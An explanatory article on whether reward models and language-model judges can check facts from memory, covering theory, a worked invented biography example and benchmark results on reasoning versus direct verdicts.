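# Can reward models check facts by reasoning alone?

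## What does a language-model judge do when it checks facts from memory?

A reward model scores or ranks another model's answers. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use these scores mainly for selection and training. In selection, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling. In training, the developers adjust the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

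Answers to ordinary questions contain many factual claims, some of them false. Many reward models now write out their reasoning before they give a score. Does that reasoning help them catch false claims when they have no search engine or reference answer and must rely on what is stored in their weights? If a reward model misses a wrong date, a system that uses it to select answers can show that date to a user, and training on its scores can push the language model towards more such answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives a rough idea of how much this matters for selection. When 113 reward models chose among 16 answers per prompt, on tests ranging from school mathematics to factual trivia, those with higher benchmark scores also tended to choose better answers (a correlation of 0.87). Of the benchmark's six parts, the one on factual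 accuracy tracked the selection results most closely.

### Scores and written reasons

The older design is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number and writes no text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual construction. The builders take a language model, remove the final layer that gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in its place a linear layer that gives a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person or an automatic check has marked one as better. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard formula for the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

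$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

and training raises this probability for the answer marked as better. A lead of 2 points, for instance, corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. Truth appears nowhere in the formula either. The model learns to favour true claims only to the extent that the labels did.

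Scalar models became popular in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's preferences. According to *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), researchers have more recently turned to generative reward models because these models can make better use of extra computation when judging. A generative reward model states its verdict in text, often within a critique. In the typical setup described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), the model receives a prompt and two answers, writes an explanation, and ends with the letter of the answer it judges better. The probability it assigns to that letter is the score. Some designs combine the two approaches. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a generator writes its own marking criteria, evaluates each answer against them, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. A scalar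 model then reads all of this and produces the final scores.

The text a model writes before its verdict is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so when there is a trace, the verdict depends on it as well as on the prompt and the answers. The model can use a date from the trace just as if the user had typed it in, even if the model invented the date.

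"Judge" here means any language model that assesses answers, whether it was trained as a reward model or only prompted to assess. The most informative judges for this subject are hybrid models, in which a user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The model's stored knowledge stays the same, so any change in accuracy has to come from how the model uses it. Comparing a scalar reward model with a generative one mixes the effect of reasoning with differences in training. *OSReward* (2026) tested the effect of switching reasoning on in judges that use screenshots to decide whether a software agent has completed its task. Reasoning raised the accuracy of one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 85.8% to 86.7%. The judges could see the evidence, however, so the result is only weak evidence about checking facts from memory.

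### Three forms of verdict

A judge may have to choose between two answers, choose the best of four, or rate each answer on an absolute scale. A judge that guesses gets 50% of the two-way choices right and 25% of the four-way choices. It helps to keep these baselines in mind when reading an accuracy figure. Suppose a judge can tell the right answer on a share $k$ of the items and guesses blindly among $n$ answers on the rest. Its accuracy is then

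$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

When $k$ is 60%, the formula gives 80% on pairs and 70% on sets of four, even though the judge's knowledge is the same. The formula is a simplification, because a judge can also rule out one or two of four answers and guess among the rest.

The chance level for absolute ratings depends on how the ratings are compared. Malik and colleagues had judges rate answers from 1 to 10 in sets of four. A judge earned one point if the correct answer alone got the highest rating, and a half, a third or a quarter of a point if two, three or four answers tied for highest and the correct one was among them. A judge that gives everything a 7 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. Generative judges tended to give several answers in a set the same rating. This is a particular problem for detecting factual errors, because one wrong year in an otherwise good paragraph may not lower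 its rating from 8 to 7, whereas in a two-way choice the differing years appear side by side.

### Judging from the weights alone

Ungrounded judging relies only on a model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state or recognise from its parameters (its weights) with no document in view. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) define the task as producing a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a single claim is true, without search results, databases or any other outside evidence. In their example, a good checker might return 0.98 for the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris". They name reward models for factual accuracy as one use of such a checker.

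Grounded judging uses external evidence, either a reference answer or documents from a search. In the common search-based version, a program splits an answer into single claims, looks for evidence on each, and has a model compare each claim with the evidence. The search may miss the decisive passage, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that no judge can then recover it. The judge may also misread a passage that the search found.

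The main argument for checking facts without retrieved evidence is that retrieval is slow. Vazhentsev and colleagues put the delay at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. A training run that scored 100,000 answers with ten claims each would need a million lookups.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows the answer to a question by pairing each correct answer with each of a set of plausible wrong ones. The model's knowledge, under a given method of scoring answers, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, if a model scores the true year of an event above three of four wrong years, its knowledge of that year is 0.75. This definition suits judging unusually well because a judge choosing between a correct answer and a wrong one is deciding one such pair.

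The definition matters because a model can recognise a fact that it fails to produce. The same researchers drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in the sample, yet a classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked it above every wrong one. This shows that the information was in the network, but not that a written verdict would have used it, since the classifier had access to signals that never appear in the model's written output.

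### Four states of a fact

For a given judge, a fact can be in one of four states. The judge can use an accessible fact without reasoning. A latent fact is stored in the judge's weights, but the judge often fails to recall it without help. A derivable fact follows from facts the judge has, but is not itself stored. An absent fact is neither stored nor derivable.

The division adapts one from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the point where the fact appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They switched thinking off for this test so that a fact the model had only worked out would not count as stored. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable responses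 were right on either task. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the original text, and the model had to pass all four. Two questions ran in the direction of the source and two were reversed, each in a different wording.

Facts that the model recalled without thinking correspond to the accessible state. Latent facts cover two groups: stored facts that the model recalled only with thinking, and stored facts that it failed to recall even then. The match is loosest for derivable facts. A model that failed the storage test but answered correctly with thinking may have inferred the fact, but it may also have guessed correctly, or the test may have missed a fact that the model had stored.

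In that study, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in training data, so these figures probably understate how many facts a judge lacks about obscure subjects, such as a village council or a minor chemist.

Whether a fact is accessible to a model also depends on the task. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail to name the band when given the club. When Calderon and colleagues turned such reversed questions into multiple choice, however, they were no harder than the direct ones. A judge's task is usually closer to multiple choice, because one of the answers it is given may contain the correct fact. Some facts that are latent for a model answering questions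 are therefore probably accessible to the same model as a judge.

### Two biographies

The engineer Maren Oskvold and her bridge are invented for this example. A user wants a short biography of her, and the judge has to choose between two answers.

Answer A: "Maren Oskvold was a Norwegian bridge engineer. Born in Bergen in 1894, she trained in Trondheim and designed the Tresvik bridge, which opened in 1931."

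Answer B is identical except that the bridge opened in 1937. Suppose that 1931 is correct.

The answers have the same style, length and tone, so the judge can't use these to choose between them. Both years also fit the rest of the text. To have a reason for choosing the correct answer, the judge needs the opening year or another fact that rules out one of the two years.

| State of the opening year | What the weights contain | What a trace could contain | Verdict |
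| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accessible | The year, ready for use | "The Tresvik bridge opened in 1931" | A, with or without the trace |
| Latent | The year, but the two answers alone often fail to bring it out | Her other bridges, the ferry that the Tresvik bridge replaced, the end of the ferry service, and then 1931 | A more often with the trace, if one of the cues works |
| Derivable | No opening year, but the facts that Oskvold spoke at the opening and died in 1934 | Both facts, and the conclusion that the bridge was open by 1934 | A, because B is impossible |
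| Absent | Nothing that bears on the year | General remarks on Norwegian bridge-building, or an invented detail about the ferry | Right about half the time |

In the latent case, the trace doesn't have to be an argument. Mentioning the ferry makes the year 1931 easier to retrieve, though it proves nothing about that year. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that the right reasoning for recall is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, even if it isn't deductive or doesn't make sense to a human reader.

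In the derivable case, what the judge can settle by reasoning depends on whether it compares two answers or rates one. Oskvold's death in 1934 rules out 1937, which is enough to choose between the two answers, but it doesn't establish that 1931 is correct. A judge rating answer A by itself could infer only that 1931 was possible, and the same would be true of 1929.

When the judge doesn't remember the year, it can still write reasoning of the same length and shape as when it does. "The ferry stopped running in 1936, so the bridge must have opened around then" reads like a recalled fact, and nothing in the sentence shows that the ferry date is invented. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, but that false intermediate facts in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely.

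### Why an arithmetic proof is different

If answer B had dated the bridge to 1889, five years before Oskvold was born, a careful reader could have rejected it without knowing anything about Norway. Every line of an arithmetic proof can be checked in a similar way, by seeing whether it follows from the lines above it, so a judge that works slowly enough can find a bad step using only what is on the page.

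Malik and colleagues print examples of both kinds. In a mathematics item, the angles of a triangle are 27°, 73° and 80°, and the wrong answers call the triangle obtuse, claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. The judge only needs to know what "obtuse" means, as practically every language model does, and compare two numbers. In an item on the difference between Test and one-day cricket, one wrong answer gives each team at least four innings in a Test match. The sentence is grammatical and contradicts nothing around it, so a judge can't find the error by rereading it unless the rule, two innings each, is stored in its weights.

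So evidence from mathematics does not automatically carry over to recall. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that generative reward models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks. The survey covers work such as mathematics and code, where much of what the judge needs is in the problem and the solution. Recall seems to need a different kind of reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* found that, on two sets of trivia-style questions, reasoning models did not produce their best reasoning for recall by default. They still benefited from an instruction to think step by step, which they do not need for mathematics or coding.

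## What can reasoning add, and what can it not add?

An ungrounded judge generates its reasoning trace using only its weights, its input text and the random numbers used to sample each token. The trace can therefore rearrange information the judge already has but cannot bring in new information from the world. Information theory makes this limit exact.

### The limit set by the weights

The argument needs five symbols:

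- $F$ is the truth of a claim, or, when a judge compares two versions of the claim, which version is true.
- $X$ is the question and the answers shown to the judge.
- $W$ is the judge's weights.
- $R$ is its reasoning trace.
- $V$ is its verdict.

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, is the amount by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The conditional form, $I(A;B \mid X)$, is the reduction for someone who already knows $X$.

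These quantities only make sense if $F$ and $W$ are random. For one claim and one finished judge, both are fixed, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. The argument therefore covers many facts and many training runs, where each run draws a fact at random and trains a judge on text from a world where that fact holds. If the training text includes a bridge's opening year, a different year would have produced slightly different weights, so $W$ carries information about $F$. If nothing in the text bears on the year, the weights would have been the same whatever the year was.

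The judge produces $R$ from $W$, $X$ and random sampling. It then produces $V$ from $W$, $X$, $R$ and more sampling. For a given $X$, the truth can therefore affect the verdict only through the weights. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Here it gives

$$I(F;V \mid X) \le I(F;W \mid X)$$

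The reasoning trace does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for ten tokens of reasoning as for a million. The limit would no longer hold if the judge could run a search, because the trace would then contain outside information.

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) contains a similar result about models that diagnose pupils' misconceptions in algebra. If a fixed model generates a chain of thought from its inputs and independent randomness, the chain adds no information about the misconception beyond what the inputs contain. A new response from the pupil could add some. According to the paper, the result does not imply that longer reasoning makes a model overconfident. Whether it does is an empirical question.

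For an absent fact, $I(F;W \mid X)$ is zero, and no amount of reasoning can beat the best guess from $X$. For the two Oskvold biographies, that guess is right about half the time. The best guess is the one an ideal statistician would make, knowing how claims of this kind usually turn out. If most engineers born in 1894 did their main work before 1935, for example, the statistician would lean towards the earlier year. A judge may do worse than this statistician, and reasoning may help it do better.

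### Why one pass may not be enough

The inequality counts all the information in the weights, including information that is hard to extract. A judge that answers without a reasoning trace gives its verdict after a single forward pass (one run of the network over the text), which may not extract everything relevant.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with encryption. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out a message from its encrypted version, so both versions carry the same mutual information about, say, the sender's plans. A reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted one. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues restrict the predictors that the reader can use. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the permitted set, and let $g[x](y)$ be the probability that predictor $g$ gives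 to outcome $y$ after seeing $x$. They define

$$H_{\mathcal{G}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g[X](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{G}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{G}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{G}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first line is the lowest average penalty that any permitted predictor can achieve, where the penalty is high if the predictor gave the actual outcome a low probability. The second line is the usable information, which is how much that lowest average penalty falls when the predictor sees $X$ instead of nothing. This is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{G}$ contains every possible function. Otherwise, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as decrypting the message does.

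For a judge, the restricted predictor is a single forward pass. Writing a trace is a bit like decrypting, because it turns information that is hard to access in the judge's weights into text that later passes can read. The analogy is loose because the same weights store the facts and process the text, whereas the message and the reader are separate in the encryption example.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) and other theoretical work explain why extra passes matter. The paper models a forward pass as a circuit with a fixed number of layers. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so a single pass can't do a calculation that needs too many dependent steps. A chain of thought supplies the missing depth. On two sets of mathematics problems, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when the experimenters erased the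 chain. Recalling a single year probably takes far fewer dependent steps than solving a competition problem, so these losses are a poor guide to how much a factual judge gains from reasoning.

Derivable facts are closer to the mathematical case. *Why think step by step?* (2023) attributes the value of chains of thought to how training text is organised, with each document usually covering a few closely related topics. To answer "What is the climate of France's capital?", a model may have to combine a text about France with another about Paris. A judge does the same when it combines two facts, that Oskvold spoke at the opening of the Tresvik bridge and that she died in 1934, to rule out 1937 as the year it opened. The inequality still holds, since the weights contained both facts from the start.

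How often the extra text also brings out a latent fact is a matter for experiments on recall.

Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is never negative, provided the permitted set of predictors includes ones that ignore the extra input. They call this condition optional ignorance. A real judge may not be able to ignore its own reasoning trace, so an invented date in the trace can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

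### A worked illustration

In an invented example, 60% of the facts a judge has to check are accessible, 15% are latent, 5% are derivable and 20% are absent. The judge compares two answers at a time and guesses at random whenever it can't use the relevant fact. Reasoning recovers half of the latent facts and all of the derivable ones.

| State of the fact | Share of choices | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Highest possible |
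| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accessible | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Latent | 15% | 7.5% | 11.25% | 15% |
| Derivable | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Absent | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 80% | 86.25% | 90% |

Reasoning makes another 12.5% of the facts usable, but accuracy rises by only 6.25 points because the judge was already guessing half of those choices correctly. With four answers to choose from, the same increase in usable facts would raise accuracy from 70% to about 79.4%, and the maximum would be 85%.

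The table doesn't account for correct verdicts that reasoning overturns. If the trace overturns 5% of the correct verdicts on accessible facts, the total falls by 3 points to 83.25%. If it overturns a little over 10%, the whole gain disappears. Even low rates matter because accessible facts are the largest group here.

When the judge does not know the relevant fact, by contrast, random changes of verdict do not lower accuracy on average, because they correct as many wrong guesses as they spoil right ones. A judge could therefore change many verdicts after reasoning and end up with almost the same accuracy. Total accuracy alone cannot show whether the reasoning trace changed no verdicts or corrected and spoiled equal numbers of them.

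### What the answers give away

The 90% ceiling assumes that the answers themselves contain no clue to which one is right. In practice they often do. The judge produces its verdict from both $X$ and $W$, so the full limit is

$$I(F;V) \le I(F;X) + I(F;W \mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the information in the question and answers. It can be large even when the judge stores no information about the subject.

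A judge may also guess better by recognising the writer's style. Suppose a stronger and a weaker model wrote the two answers, and the judge can tell which is which. If the stronger model is right in 70% of the cases where the judge would otherwise flip a coin, the judge in the illustration scores 88% without reasoning and 91.75% with it. Both scores are higher than before, but reasoning now adds only 3.75 points instead of 6.25, because the judge's guesses are better. The highest possible score rises to 94%. If the same cue pointed to the wrong answer 70% of the time, accuracy without reasoning would fall to 72%. A judge that has learned to trust polished writing is exposed to this error when the more polished answer is wrong about obscure facts.

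Hedging is also an unreliable sign of error. A writer who puts "probably" before a date may be less sure of it and more likely to be wrong. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that bluffs are often overconfident and specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". A judge that marks down hedged claims would then favour the bluff over the honest answer.

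Internal contradictions are better evidence of an error. If an answer gives two different opening years for the same bridge, at least one is wrong, and reasoning may well help a judge notice this, as it does with a bad step in a proof. Higher accuracy on factual questions therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge recalled more facts, since it may only have read the answers more closely.

How a researcher makes the wrong answers also affects how much the judge can get from $X$. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare two false claims about the capital of France. "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London", because a judge only has to know that a banana isn't a city. Pairs of right and wrong answers that match in style, length and plausibility are a much better test of stored knowledge.

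### Errors in writing and errors in judging

Kalai and colleagues connect a model's mistakes in writing with its mistakes in telling valid statements from false ones. They give a base model, which is a language model after its initial training on text and before any training on feedback, a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half are drawn uniformly at random from the plausible errors. The model's own probabilities are used to classify each response, which is accepted if the model would write it with a probability above $1/n_{\text{error}}$, where $n_{\text{error}}$ is the smallest number of plausible errors for any prompt.

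Let $\text{err}$ be the rate at which the model writes errors, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the rate at which it misclassifies the test items, and $n_{\text{valid}}$ the largest number of valid responses for any prompt. The theorem is

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{error}}} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted responses and the total the training distribution gives to them. The theorem assumes the training distribution contains no errors. Real text contains some, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to make the model produce more errors.

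If the question is a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction in the formula is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the test items, it must give wrong answers at least 19.5% of the time.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with what the model writes. Each false response the classifier accepts makes up at most $1/(2n_{\text{error}})$ of the test items for its prompt, but the model writes it with probability more than $1/n_{\text{error}}$, at least twice as often. Calibration matters when the classifier rejects valid responses, because a calibrated model gives the rejected responses as much total probability as the training distribution does. The few valid responses among them can account for only a little of that total, since each has probability at most $1/n_{\text{error}}$,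 and the rest goes to errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is normally small after initial training, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can change this. The bound does not make errors inevitable for every system. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" never writes a falsehood.

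The theorem is useful for reward models mainly because it implies that a calibrated base model that rarely writes errors must also be good at this classification problem. Such a model may still be a poor judge, because a reward model has to assess errors that another language model wrote, and these may be more convincing than random ones. A generative reward model also gives its verdict in text instead of applying a threshold to its probabilities.

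### Facts with no pattern

The part of the paper that bears most directly on absent facts deals with what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. In this setting, the correct answer to each prompt is a uniformly random choice, independent of the answers to all other prompts. Birthdays are close to this, since knowing a thousand of them gives no help with the next. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the share of those examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

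$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{n_{\text{error}}} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The third term lowers this bound by almost 12 percentage points with a million examples, but by only about 1.5 with 100 million.

The proof includes an algorithm that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, so the result doesn't mean that models can't learn a fact from a single appearance. The algorithm's errors come from birthdays it has never seen, and the singleton rate is an estimate of how common those are. A birdwatcher can use the same method. If many of the species in her notebook appear only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen yet.

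Training gave the model no information about the unseen birthdays, so the proof treats them as if they were drawn at random after training ended. Any classifier then has an expected error rate of one half on them. This is a more concrete form of the data-processing argument, and it applies equally to a judge that writes a trace, however long the trace is.

Reasoning can help a model count letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which answered without a long reasoning trace, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. The prompt contained everything needed, but in a form that was hard to use, because the model received the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K. Reasoning put the word into a form the model could count, but it could not have supplied a birthday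 the model had never seen.

Real facts also differ in how often they appear in training text, and a model may need to see a fact fewer times to verify it than to state it. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on share-index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score only 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. It could neither state nor verify facts that had too little coverage.

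Increasing the models' reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve verification overall. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements, and it reduced Gemini 3's bias towards acceptance. This is roughly what we would expect if the models either could already recall most of these facts or had never stored them. A share index's closing price on a particular day can be inferred from almost nothing else, and few related memories would help a model recall it. Biographies and historical events are connected to many more facts, so extra reasoning might help more with them.

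## Are judges that reason first more accurate about facts?

Judges that reason before giving a verdict are usually more accurate than judges that don't when results are averaged over many kinds of task. The gain is large in mathematics and code but small on factual questions, where reasoning sometimes makes judges worse.

### The average gain

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small hybrid Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark for reward models, using the same prompts with thinking mode on and off. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that always favoured the first answer would score only 50%.

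| Model | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.6B | On | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B | Off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B | On | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 4B | Off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 4B | On | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Thinking added about 10 points to each model's average over the four categories. About half of the total gain came from the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code.

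Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. The researchers also combined several verdicts that the models gave without thinking, which took three times the usual computation. This raised the 4B model's accuracy on Reasoning by only 0.7 points, from 77.1% to 77.8%. Thinking raised accuracy to 96.1% with about two and a half times the usual computation.

On Safety, written marking rules helped the two larger models more than thinking did. The 4B model scored 95.3% with the rules in its prompt and 87.7% with thinking instead. A safety verdict depends on which policy the judge is supposed to apply, and a judge can't work out the details of a policy it hasn't seen. A fact missing from its weights poses a similar problem.

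Thinking also made the 4B model less sensitive to answer length. When another model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to make it longer, the judge's verdicts were consistent 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% with it. This could help a model judge facts even if it recalls nothing new, because a false answer may well be the longer one.

RewardBench can't show how much thinking helps with facts, because it has no category for factual accuracy. Malik and colleagues added one in RewardBench 2.

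### Mathematics and knowledge questions

The evidence for each subject is clearer in ordinary question answering. Multiple-choice questions are especially relevant because the model has to pick out a correct statement among several wrong ones, much as a judge does.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen-2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, none of which has a built-in reasoning mode. For direct answers, the models could write only 32 tokens on most tests, enough for an answer but not much working. For step-by-step answers, they could write up to 2,048. Each model answered 800 questions per test, except on the code test, which has 164.

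| Test | Content | Direct answers (range over models) | Step by step (range over models) | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 13.8–39.9% | 73.6–93.8% | 60.6 points |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 4.7–31.9% | 63.3–87.3% | 60.5 points |
| MMLU | 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law | 68.8–82.0% | 71.3–84.4% | 3.2 points |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 82.2–94.5% | 85.5–95.2% | 1.4 points |
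| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 51.8–74.4% | 45.7–85.4% | 1.2 points |

On HumanEval, reasoning raised the 32B model's score by 23 points and lowered the 7B model's by 29, and these effects partly cancel out in the average.

Reasoning didn't lower scores on MMLU or ARC-Challenge, though Kurtulush had expected it to, on the theory that extra text only adds noise when a question needs no working. But it did turn many correct answers into wrong ones. For the 7B model on MMLU, reasoning corrected 80 answers and spoiled 44. On ARC-Challenge it corrected 39 and spoiled 39, so accuracy didn't change. The 32B model changed fewer answers on MMLU, correcting 46 and spoiling 27.

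Even a gain of 3.2 points probably overstates how much reasoning helped with recall, since MMLU includes mathematics. Kurtulush cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers by Sprague and colleagues, which found that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Chains of thought did not reliably help on questions with no mathematics.

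These tests may understate the benefit of reasoning first. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are widely available online, so the models' training data may have included the questions and answers, and a model that has memorised an answer does not need to reason to reach it. Direct answers also score so high on ARC-Challenge that there is little room for improvement. Kurtulush acknowledges both problems.

Memorisation doesn't explain the gains in mathematics. When Kurtulush used a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, reasoning still added 60 to 65 points.

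Judging a long answer is also harder in one respect than picking from a list of short options, because the judge first has to notice which claims are doubtful. Reasoning could help with this even if it does little to help the judge recall facts.

### One judge with reasoning on and off

The most direct evidence about judges comes from *Reasoning Is Not Free* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions. Every item had two answers, one marked as better.

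Two of the benchmarks include items about facts. Of JudgeBench's 620 items, 308 test knowledge and are based on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, such as physics, chemistry and law. RewardBench 2 has 475 items on factual accuracy.

Overall, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. With reasoning, the 1.7B model wrote about 19 times as many tokens, and the other two wrote about 6 times as many.

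Relative to the extra compute it used, reasoning first helped most in mathematics and code. On knowledge and safety the gains were limited, and in some cases accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues plot the results for each subject but don't list the figures. From reading individual cases, they found that judges usually reach the same verdict with or without reasoning first on factual recall and short questions.

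The more often a judge gives the same verdict with and without reasoning, the less reasoning can improve its accuracy. If there are only two possible answers and the two verdicts differ, exactly one is right. So if they differ on 10% of items, reasoning can add at most 10 percentage points, and only if the verdict with reasoning is right every time they differ. Matching verdicts can still be wrong, since both may rely on the same false belief.

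The number of items also limits what these results can show. If the modes disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ items and the true difference in accuracy is small, the standard error of the measured difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 308 items and disagreement on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.5 points. A real gain or loss of 3 points on JudgeBench's knowledge items would then be hard to distinguish from no change. The large gains in mathematics and code are much easier to detect.

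Even with reasoning off, the judges had to write a short explanation before the verdict. The study therefore measures what a long reasoning trace adds to a short explanation, and the gain over an immediate verdict could be larger. The prompts also told the judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, so a judge could notice a wrong date and still prefer the answer that contained it.

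Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns in the cases they examined, and they give an example of each.

**Reasoning helps when the judge has to check something step by step.** One mathematics item depends on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The total is 8, but one answer missed that 49 counts twice because it is 7 × 7. The judge chose this answer for its more detailed explanations when it didn't use long reasoning, but chose correctly when it used long reasoning and worked out the total.

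**Reasoning is unnecessary when the right choice is already clear.** In one item, one answer attributes the reddish colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose iron oxide in both modes. Zhang and colleagues attribute cases like this to surface cues, but nothing in the wording shows that copper oxide is wrong. It seems more likely that the judge could recall the fact without a long reasoning trace.

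**Reasoning makes judges less accurate when it brings in irrelevant considerations.** In a medical item about testing a patient's sense of vibration, one answer settles on option D, which the benchmark marks as correct, and the other favours option I, a 128 Hz tuning fork. Without long reasoning, the judge accepted options D, G and I, then chose the right answer because it was more detailed and committed to a single option. With long reasoning, the judge decided that option I was correct and chose the wrong answer.

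The vibration item is weaker evidence that reasoning hurts accuracy than it looks. The short verdict was right and the verdict after reasoning was wrong, but both were guesses, because the judge clearly couldn't identify the correct option.

Another experiment by the same researchers gives better evidence that reasoning can make a judge less accurate. They trained a small network, called a router, to choose for each item between a judge that reasons at length and one that doesn't. In one test with two related Llama models, one trained to reason and one not, the router reached 80.9% accuracy. Using the reasoning model for every item gave 79.9% and cost about 40% more. Because the router only chooses between the two judges, it can beat the reasoning judge only if the other judge is sometimes right when the reasoning judge is wrong. The researchers don't break this result down by subject, so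 it doesn't show how often this happens with facts.

The Qwen3 judges could not predict when reasoning would help. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whether they needed to reason about an item, the answer was yes more than 99% of the time.

Qwen3 and similar open models learn to reason mostly by solving problems with checkable answers. Other developers have trained models specifically to reason about judgements. Zhang and colleagues mention RM-R1, a 2025 reward model, among several projects in which reinforcement learning on judging tasks further improved evaluation. This training might help more with facts than a general reasoning mode does, especially if the training rewards recall.

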